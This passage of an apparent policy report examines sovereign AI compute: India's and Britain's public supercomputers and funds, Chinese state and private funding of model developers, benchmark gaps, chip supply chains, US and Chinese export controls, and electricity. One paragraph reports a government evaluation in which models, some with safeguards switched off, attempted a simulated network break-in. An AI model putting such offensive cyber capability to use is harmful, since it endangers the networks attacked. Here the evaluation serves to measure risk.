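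Joshi calls this "managed interdependence", meaning that India accepts foreign money and hardware but keeps authority over what happens to its data. That is a good arrangement for a country with a small AI budget, but it gives India less control over the hardware. G42 is reportedly planning a network of such facilities that it would build, own and operate for governments, with India as the first customer. If India gets the machine on those terms, it will need G42 to keep running it and the US government to keep allowing exports of new chips.

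The Indian government has also ordered its own computer, a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi. It will handle official work that has to stay on government hardware. Its capacity will be only about a seventh of the Emirati machine's.

### Isambard-AI and the Sovereign AI Unit

Britain's AI Research Resource is a network of public supercomputers for AI. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for training. Its users include Cosine, which is building a coding system for banks, infrastructure operators and security agencies, according to ITPro's *Nvidia touts its contribution to UK sovereign AI plans*.

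The UK government wants the network to have twenty times its early-2025 capacity by 2030. Twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI alone would equal about 108,000 H100s, close to the minimum for one finished large European gigafactory. By then, the network will probably use much newer chips and need fewer of them.

The Sovereign AI Unit invests public money in young British companies through the £500 million UK Sovereign AI Fund. The fund offers them £1 million to £10 million each, quick visas for foreign staff and up to a million chip-hours on public supercomputers. In August the government opened the first competitions under a separate £100 million scheme to buy AI for public services, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).

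Its investments so far are in specialists:

- Fractile designs AI chips. It raised more than £500 million in November at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*.
- Potential Sciences uses physics-based AI to design medicines. It received computing time as well as money (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*).
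- Agon builds simulated battlefields for training military AI. Its funding round was $70 million (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*).
- Cursive works on AI systems that keep learning after release.

The sums for Fractile and Agon are whole funding rounds, which included private investors. At Fractile's valuation, a £10 million investment would buy about 0.2 percent of the company. The state can help such companies grow, but stakes of that size won't stop them from moving abroad or selling to an American company. The fund's whole £500 million would pay for less than six days of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate.

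### Growth Zones and Stargate UK

Britain relies on private companies for most of its larger data centres. In AI Growth Zones, the government offers these companies faster planning approval and help with grid connections. The American cloud company CoreWeave is building in the zones, but the most prominent project planned for them has stalled.

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025. OpenAI was to "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The only named site was Cobalt Park, in the north-east Growth Zone. When OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, nobody had applied for planning permission or started building there, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

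OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought its plans for a share sale were probably another reason. The original commitment was weak in any case. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had not been to a key site before it announced the project. As of October, OpenAI said it was still exploring Stargate UK but had not taken the chips.

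That month Microsoft also reportedly withdrew from a £2 billion Nscale project at Loughton, near London, which was to have 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip is counted as three H100s, the site would have had about 13 times Isambard-AI's computing power. Grid officials had said that the site might not get electricity until the 2030s, though Microsoft gave no reason for withdrawing. Google has since reportedly agreed to take capacity at another Nscale site, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). American companies therefore still want British capacity, but they can easily go elsewhere when a site is delayed.

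The government estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, compared with about 2 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds today. On October 28 it promised to move "strategic" projects up the queue for grid connections if they meet conditions on energy costs, local benefits and security. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the government has not yet defined "strategic".

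### Google DeepMind's headquarters

Google DeepMind, the London-based lab that develops Gemini, is American-owned. Google bought it in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, appoints its leaders, sets its budget, owns its models and decides where to train them. A law that widened British ministers' powers to block takeovers on national security grounds took effect in 2022, eight years after the sale.

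An American order like the one against Anthropic in June, which covered even the company's own foreign employees, could stop British researchers in London from using a Gemini model they had helped build, and the British government would have no copy to give them.

Britain benefits from DeepMind's jobs and taxes, and from the British companies that some of its researchers go on to found. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* mentions OpenAI's plan to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, which should bring similar benefits. But the hub will give Britain no more control over GPT models than DeepMind gives it over Gemini.

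### What shared chips can and cannot do

For a rough comparison, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, to reach about a gigawatt this year. That would equal nearly 1.3 million H100s if Colossus 2 provides as much computing power per megawatt as Epoch AI expects of Stargate UAE.

| System | Approximate size in H100s | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | Operating |
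| G42 and Cerebras machine in India | 8,000 | Agreed |
| IndiaAI Mission | 45,000, if its average chip equals an H100 | Partly in use |
| British network in 2030 | 108,000 | Announced |
| Colossus 2 | 1.3 million | Projected for 2026 |

The public systems are large enough for academic work and small models. Isambard-AI could repeat the training of Sarvam 30B in under two days. A British start-up that received the maximum of a million chip-hours could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than Sarvam 105B needed and half of what A.X K1 needed. That is enough to train a good national-language model or a specialised model in biology or chemistry.

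Other users need computing time too. One maximum award takes up all of Isambard-AI for almost eight days, so the machine could support at most 47 such awards a year, with no time left for universities. India's 237 projects received an average of 39,000 hours each, the equivalent of four or five chips running for a year. That is enough for a student or a small company to do useful work, but not for a lab to test hundreds of ideas before a large training run.

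If the largest training runs of 2026 took 10²⁷ FLOP, as the growth since GPT-4 implies, a single developer would need years to match one, even with all of its country's public computing time. The run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for 19 years. It would take more than two years on India's 45,000 chips, which would be hard to use together because they belong to different companies and are spread over several cities.

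Temporary grants of computing time are also poorly suited to serving customers, because a company cannot promise a hospital reliable service when its grant may not be renewed. Sarvam trained its model on subsidised chips but had to find its own for Token Factory. It is also working with partners to bring more powerful training hardware to India for its larger models.

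## China: state support behind the closest rivals

China is the only country outside the United States whose AI developers come close to the frontier. Its government spends heavily on AI, but has put far more into chips than into the companies that train models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, three of the country's strongest developers, built their models mostly with private money. China is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that public money can create a rival to the American labs.

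### Who paid for the models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek rejected outside capital for years, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). High-Flyer's money therefore paid for V3 and R1, the cheap models that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. DeepSeek still had no outside shareholders when it released V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026.

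It changed its mind soon afterwards because it needed more computing power and wanted to give employees shares. Rivals had started hiring its researchers, including Luo Fuli, who now leads the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models.

Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) reported in May that a state fund for AI would lead DeepSeek's first share sale. The fund did invest, but state investors together supplied only 2 percent of the money, according to figures from The Information that 杨 (2026) relays in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*.

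| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total raised | Over 50bn yuan ($7.4bn) | 105.5bn yuan ($15.8bn) |
| State investors | 2%, about 1bn yuan | 27%, about 28.5bn yuan |
| Tencent | 10bn yuan | 10bn yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5bn yuan | 10bn yuan |
| Liang Wenfeng | About 20bn yuan | Not disclosed |

The state's first investment was small, but The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up.

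State-owned companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life joined the second funding round. Across both rounds, state investors supplied about 19 percent of the money. Their investment will help pay for DeepSeek's next models, but it came too late to fund V4.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, relied on venture capital. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, and it had raised more than $5.5 billion by September 2026 from investors including Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026). Several investors, including China Mobile, put in more than $2 billion in May. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) puts Moonshot's annualised revenue at $1 billion in early October, up from $300 million in June. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about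 80 times as much.

Alibaba pays for its Qwen models out of its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It now wants 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

These companies are privately owned but not independent of the state. Moonshot had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China before regulators would consider its share sale, and regulators have reportedly opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek.

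### What the state contributes

The largest sums go to the chip industry. The table shows the main forms of support that have a published amount.

| Support | Amount | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third national chip fund ("Big Fund III") | 344bn yuan ($47.5bn) | May 2024 | Committed |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | $8.8bn | Early 2025 | Committed, partly invested |
| State investors' shares in DeepSeek | About 29.5bn yuan ($4.4bn) | June and October 2026 | Invested |
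| Shanghai's computing vouchers | 600m yuan (about $84m) | July 2025 | Announced |

The $8.8 billion AI fund is small compared with what leading AI companies spend. It would pay for two and a half months of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate, and Alibaba alone has announced plans to spend six times as much.

Local governments issue vouchers that cover part of a company's computing bill. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, Shanghai's vouchers would buy a year's use of about 4,800 chips, slightly fewer than Britain has in Isambard-AI. Some cities also subsidise AI professionals. Chatham House notes that Shenzhen offers them free housing and lower rents.

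The national computing network, "East Data, West Computing", dates from February 2022. It moves computing from the crowded coast to inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several of these provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. For a one-gigawatt site, a 50 percent discount would save about $265 million a year, far less than the $7 billion in value that its chips could lose.

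Cheap electricity also helps compensate for Chinese chips using more power for the same work. The government has still pushed hard for companies to buy them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips and to remove foreign ones from sites in an early stage of construction. Orders like this guarantee customers for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, but hurt developers who would rather have Nvidia's.

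State promotion has also produced waste. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments had encouraged inexperienced investors to build, often in remote places that suit training better than serving users. Those reports are old, and demand has grown a great deal since. Moonshot was short of capacity this summer, but small, scattered data centres with the wrong chips would not have helped it much.

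### Kimi K3 against the American models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its parameters by July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on its general index, the third-highest score. That put K3 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

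K3 did particularly well on office work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, it scored 1668, between Opus 4.8 with 1600 and Fable 5 with 1760. It was less reliable on facts. When it did not know an answer, it gave a wrong one 51 percent of the time instead of declining, up from 39 percent for its predecessor. It cost $0.94 per task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

K3 also reached first place for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) on Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers from two models, but it later lost that position. The table shows selected Arena scores for November 16 to 22, from IT之家.

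| Model | Developer | Overall score and rank | Front-end coding score and rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 (1st) | 1769 (4th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 (7th) | 1824 (1st) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 (22nd) | 1659 (22nd) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 1484 (26th) | 1670 (21st) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1482 (29th) | 1683 (17th) |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Not yet ranked | 1751 (9th) |

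The overall ranks make the gap look larger than it is. By the usual formula for such scores, Gemini 4 Carbon's 45-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro means that users prefer it in about 56 percent of votes. In front-end coding, they would choose Fable 5.2 over K3.1 Pro about 69 percent of the time.

Moonshot's newer model, K3.1 Pro, is better than K3 at front-end coding, but the overall difference between them is within the margin of error. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is now the strongest Chinese model for front-end coding.

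The American lead is wider on harder tests than in votes, which measure what users like. Artificial Analysis has revised its index since July, and K3 scored 44 on the October version. In November Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If the two scores are on the same scale, K3 was 21 points behind.

The gap is similar in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July test in which British and American government evaluators ran K3 on a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full break-in. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same results.

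### Why estimates of the gap differ

Most estimates in months use the same method as Frandroid's for Mistral, counting back to the first American model that scored as well.

| Source of the estimate | Chinese model | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 2–3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Frandroid | Kimi K3 | About 5 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | V4-Pro | About 8 months |

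Tech Times reports the estimates from DeepSeek and CAISI, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026) reports the British one. The British institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it sees Chinese open-weight models catching up.

Three of the four estimates cover V4-Pro, so the choice of model cannot explain why they disagree, but the choice of tests probably can. CAISI used nine tests, two of which it keeps private. Developers can tune a model to published tests, sometimes without meaning to, but not to questions they have never seen. DeepSeek also has an obvious interest in a low estimate.

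Converting points into months adds uncertainty. V4-Pro scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scores 154.7. That suggests a lag of more than four months. But V4-Pro's true score could be from about 147 to 157, so the two models might be equally good.

In 2026, Chinese models have generally trailed the American frontier by about four to eight months at release. The gap grows between releases, as it does for Mistral, but Chinese companies release strong models much more often. Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba all released new ones this autumn.

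### Less computing power

The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). OpenAI used about that much for GPT-4 in 2023. Extrapolation puts the largest American runs at 10²⁷ FLOP this year, which would make them 50 times bigger. CSET estimates that the United States has five times as much total computing power as China.

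Chinese developers have therefore had to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek says V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation and 10 percent of the working memory that its predecessor needed to handle a text of a million tokens. American companies point to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, as another explanation for Chinese models' performance. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the practice. Beijing calls the charge groundless, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026), and Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance.

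China's access to Nvidia chips depends on both the American and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200, the chip SK Telecom used for A.X K1. The department capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and continued to bar sales of the newer Blackwell chips. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials blocked H200s that month, before Beijing approved a first batch.

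Chip supplies evidently remain tight. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive. American officials have alleged that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Moonshot has not disclosed what hardware it used for K3.

Huawei is the main alternative, and V4 runs on its chips, though running a model is easier than training one. Huawei says its Ascend 950 performs about a thousand trillion low-precision operations a second. An H200 performs twice as many. The Atlas 950, which Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July, is designed to link 8,192 Ascend 950s. It would have roughly the computing power of 4,100 H100s, which is less than Isambard-AI has.

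Huawei could make up for its slower chips if it could produce enough of them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, Amazon would install as many chips in a little over three months.

China is also limited by memory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which South Korean and American companies make best, and the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT is trying to develop a replacement. CXMT and SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, both bought shares in DeepSeek's second round, though they invested only 1 billion to 3 billion yuan each. DeepSeek is therefore partly owned by its suppliers, much as Anthropic is by Google and Amazon.

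State funding matters most in chipmaking. China's national chip funds have backed SMIC for years, and without SMIC, Chinese labs would depend entirely on chips that the US government can withhold. Public money has therefore done more to sustain Chinese AI development under American export controls than to create the country's best models.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. They took comments until November 15. The draft covers a large model's parameters, source code and training methods if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk:

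- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. No released Chinese model had reached that by October 20.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The last condition could apply to almost any successful model, because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. The parameter limit will also cover more models as they grow. Alibaba plans to build some with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

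Chinese models could still be exported under the control, and the exceptions are generous. Anything already public is exempt, and the government promises simple procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source technology. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export.

The American order of June cut off remote access to Fable 5, while the Chinese draft would leave remote access alone and control the model's parameters. The Chinese approach could cause more trouble for a country that wants to run models on its own machines.

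CNAS finds that national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's model. These countries can keep the versions they have, as can India's Sarvam. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) sees future releases as the source of uncertainty for Indian businesses.

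Custom work is more exposed to the export controls. The ministries already require exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including deals under way. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer in Shenzhen, says in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that the requirement covers certain international licensing arrangements. A deal like Humain's, which commissioned a model from MiniMax, could need registration if the model or its underlying technology is on the list.

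Chinese companies may keep the parameters of their best models private even if the government lets them publish. Alibaba did not release the parameters of Qwen4-Max and promised to release only smaller versions. Any country that relies on Chinese open models depends on commercial decisions in Hangzhou and Beijing as well as on export licences.

### What other countries could copy

Private investors put $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, according to Chatham House. That was about twice as much as in Britain but less than a tenth of the American total, so venture capital does not explain China's position. The figures exclude much of what companies like Alibaba and High-Flyer spend on their own models, which is harder for a government to arrange.

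Power is easier to supply. China added 278 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. If those panels average 15 percent of their maximum output over a year, they generate about as much electricity as 40 one-gigawatt data centres would use. Few countries could build at that scale, but France and the Gulf states could power several large data centres.

A government can also encourage competition. At least eight Chinese companies train large models, and researchers who move between them take their knowledge along. Europe has only Mistral, and Japan chose a single consortium. South Korea's contest was closer to the Chinese pattern, but the ministry eliminated companies that in China would have continued with other investors' money.

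China's home market is harder to reproduce. The European Union and India have enough people, but their companies and citizens can use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Chinese developers could gain hundreds of millions of users without competing against them. To give Mistral the same protection, a European government would have to stop its own businesses from using the best models.

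Smaller countries also cannot train as many engineers as China, and Chatham House considers it unrealistic for them to try. A domestic chip industry would take them the longest to build. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, yet Huawei's 2026 chip still performs low-precision calculations at only half the speed of an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2024.

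## Chips, export licences and electricity: why money does not buy computing power at once

Outside China, most sovereign AI programmes depend on American-designed chips. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and its actual share is probably higher, because the chips for some projects have not yet been named. AMD, Intel and Cerebras, the other AI chip designers that appear in at least two projects, are American too.

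Buyers have to wait for these chips even when they have the money. Abu Dhabi agreed its AI deal with Washington in May 2025, and Stargate UAE's first buildings are expected to start running only in December 2026. That is a 19-month wait for a buyer with more money, land and political access than most governments have.

| Stage | Who controls it | Known waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | TSMC | Newest production lines full through 2028; a new factory takes two to four years |
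| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Shortage could last until 2030 |
| Packaging and testing | Mostly TSMC | Up to eight months just for new equipment |
| Allocation | Nvidia | From about two months to more than a year |
| Export licence | US Commerce Department | None for most allies, often months for others |
| Site and electricity | Grid companies and local authorities | From weeks to find a site to years for a connection |

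Some of these stages overlap. A government can build the data centre while it waits for the chips, but it cannot use either without the other.

### Making the chip

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, produces about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. In 2024 and 2025 electricity shortages were the most common obstacle for AI companies, but by May 2026 chip production had become the tighter limit, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

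TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines make both Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's TPUs. They ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100 percent by the end of that year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Customers have booked the newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028. They also booked the whole output of a planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction started.

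The shortage goes back to 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the main memory makers invested less than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. His caution is understandable, since a chip factory costs billions and would sit idle if AI companies cancelled their orders.

Memory makers have even more reason to be careful. Past gluts drove most of them out of business, and of the more than 20 large makers in the 1990s, only three remain. The stacked, high-bandwidth memory in AI chips uses three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose more than sixfold in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could continue until 2030.

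TSMC then joins the processors to the memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. In May, CNAS described this stage as tight but easing. But in July, Wei called packaging capacity "extremely tight", Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Testing is also slow. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

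Packaging should improve before the other stages do, although more packaging capacity won't increase the supply of processors or memory. Industry estimates put TSMC's capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects demand to average 180,000 a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If TSMC reaches the target and the demand forecast is right, it could catch up during 2027. Amazon will also move some of its packaging to Intel that year, and Google plans to follow in 2028.

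### Who gets the output

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still had most of TSMC's advanced capacity in September, though Amazon was gaining a larger share for its own chips. TSMC favours Apple because Apple has been a reliable customer for years. CNAS finds that TSMC reserves capacity for such customers even when others would pay more.

TSMC has reportedly refused requests for extra capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who want more than their allocation next year may have to pay premiums that could raise some of their costs by as much as 25 percent. Long contracts also reserve much of the memory and processor capacity, so some of it is unavailable even to buyers willing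 to pay more.

Governments usually buy from Nvidia or a cloud company, so they also depend on how Nvidia divides its supply. Nvidia does not publish its waiting list, but it favours firm orders. In March 2026, when sales of an older chip to China stalled, Nvidia switched the production capacity to Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and others had confirmed orders.

A little over a year after Nvidia announced the plan to supply South Korea, the country's government had received about three-fifths of the chips it bought. Saudi Arabia's Humain expects the first chips from its October agreement within about two months, but most of them from mid-2027 onwards.

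Governments want few chips compared with world production. DIGITIMES expects chip companies to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. Judging by Humain's plans, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 300,000 Vera Rubin chips, just over 1 percent of those shipments. All seven European gigafactories could meet their minimum requirements with about 83,000 chips, or 0.3 percent. The shortage therefore does not rule out a large national data centre, but a government has to order early and commit to a firm quantity, which is difficult when its parliament approves the money one year at a time.

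Waiting for prices to fall is also riskier than it used to be. The rental price of computing power fell for years as chips improved, but CNAS found in May that an H100, which dates from 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Hourly rent for the newer B200 rose by about 15 percent between January and March 2026. If rents kept rising, a fixed budget for computing time, like the EU's, would buy fewer hours each year.

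### Export licences

The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia in October 2023. A year later it created a scheme to approve trusted foreign data centres in advance, so that their suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment, according to ThePrint.

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences worldwide. It also covered the parameters of some AI models. Exporters could ship on the old terms until May 15, according to JD Supra. On May 13 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

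Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the older licence requirements, which covered about 40 countries, stayed in place. Washington then made separate deals with the Gulf states. The table lists the largest known purchase approvals, not deliveries.

| Country | Approved | Date | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 | November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements |
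| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain | November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips | November 2026 | Up to 200,000 must go to American-owned data centres |

The figures for G42 and Humain come from the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* and count chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300. They are much lower than the 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's preliminary agreement of May 2025, which The Express Tribune reported would run at least until 2027.

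The US government's main worry was that the chips, or access to them, would end up with Chinese companies. Scarcity does not explain the low numbers. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips in 2026. At that rate, G42's 35,000 would be about two days' output.

It has since become more generous. Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* that the rest of Qatar's chips, about 100,000, will go to QAI, the country's state-owned AI company. Soon after that approval, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. This was Nvidia's first major deal since Jensen Huang returned as chief executive after briefly resigning.

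Since July 2026, UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have been able to import advanced chips into the UAE without individual licences. So have eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to the Federal Register, the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. Other companies can apply for the same status, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. Ordinary licences can take months, according to The Jerusalem Post.

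### The rules in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, formally abolished the diffusion rule and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences. The agency considers the risk of diversion higher there. The new rules took effect on November 19, 2026, but the agency is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so details could still change.

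Buyers in most allied countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, do not need a licence for chips they use themselves. American companies are also exempt in the five new countries if their suppliers report the shipments. Amazon can therefore expand in Singapore without a licence, while the Singaporean developers of SEA-LION would need one to import the same chips. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over the national programmes intended to replace them.

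Qatar's approval and the UAE's list of exempt companies have a similar effect, since much of the new capacity in both countries will belong to American companies or serve them. CNAS considers this good policy for the United States and wants Washington to export "aggressively" to allies, because most exported chips go to data centres that American companies build abroad. A foreign government that wants the chips for its own developers benefits less.

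### Control after delivery

The November rules also cover how foreign data centres use their chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s. It equals only about 100 Vera Rubin chips at the rate EuroHPC uses to compare chips.

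Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites, because the rules count the sites together. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the limit also applies when a data centre's customer is training models for a Chinese company. If the data centre will not provide customer information, US officials will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

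American export controls still apply after the chips are installed. A data centre that bought its chips for local users and later wants to rent many of them to Alibaba would need an American licence, even if it has owned the chips for years (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence.

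This restriction is a problem for Humain's plan to be a neutral "Switzerland". Humain can still run Chinese open-weight models for Saudi users, because the rule concerns who receives the computing power. But Washington would have to approve before a Chinese developer such as MiniMax could train its next model on a few thousand of Humain's chips. The rule therefore removes some of the most obvious large tenants for any data centre that cannot attract American ones.

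The United States can punish an operator by refusing future exports or putting the company on a trade blacklist, but the rule gives it no way to switch off a chip remotely. An operator that has to replace its chips every five years or so has good reason to worry about both penalties. Monitoring may also become closer, as the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

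CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that American offers of "sovereign AI" let partners decide how to set up and govern their systems, while the chips, models and cloud software remain American. That may be acceptable for a hospital network or a tax office, but it gives little protection to a government that fears another order like the one in June.

### Electricity and sites

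Data centres need electricity as well as chips, and foreign states can sometimes do better than the United States at supplying it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the returns on data centres in different countries and found that how soon a site gets power matters far more than the price of that power. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Carnegie concludes that companies should be willing to pay at least twice the American price for electricity if they can start a year sooner.

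At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site running at full power uses about $53 million worth of electricity a year. If the price doubled, the extra cost would take more than nine years to reach $500 million, and by then the owner would have replaced the chips at least once.

The United States has fairly cheap electricity, but waiting for a grid connection can delay a site by years. In Europe, price is a problem too. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. At those prices, a one-gigawatt site would pay roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion more a year than one in the United States. This disadvantage is small next to the yearly loss in value of the site's chips. Waits for power vary widely within Europe. France has a large surplus of nuclear power, whereas one British site that Microsoft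 reportedly abandoned might not have had electricity until the 2030s.

The Gulf states have the strongest position because their governments can find land and plan power stations quickly, though the war with Iran has raised the cost of building there. Andrea Zanon points out in The National that the UAE also does not let companies sign their own contracts with renewable power producers. This could put off American cloud companies with clean-energy targets.

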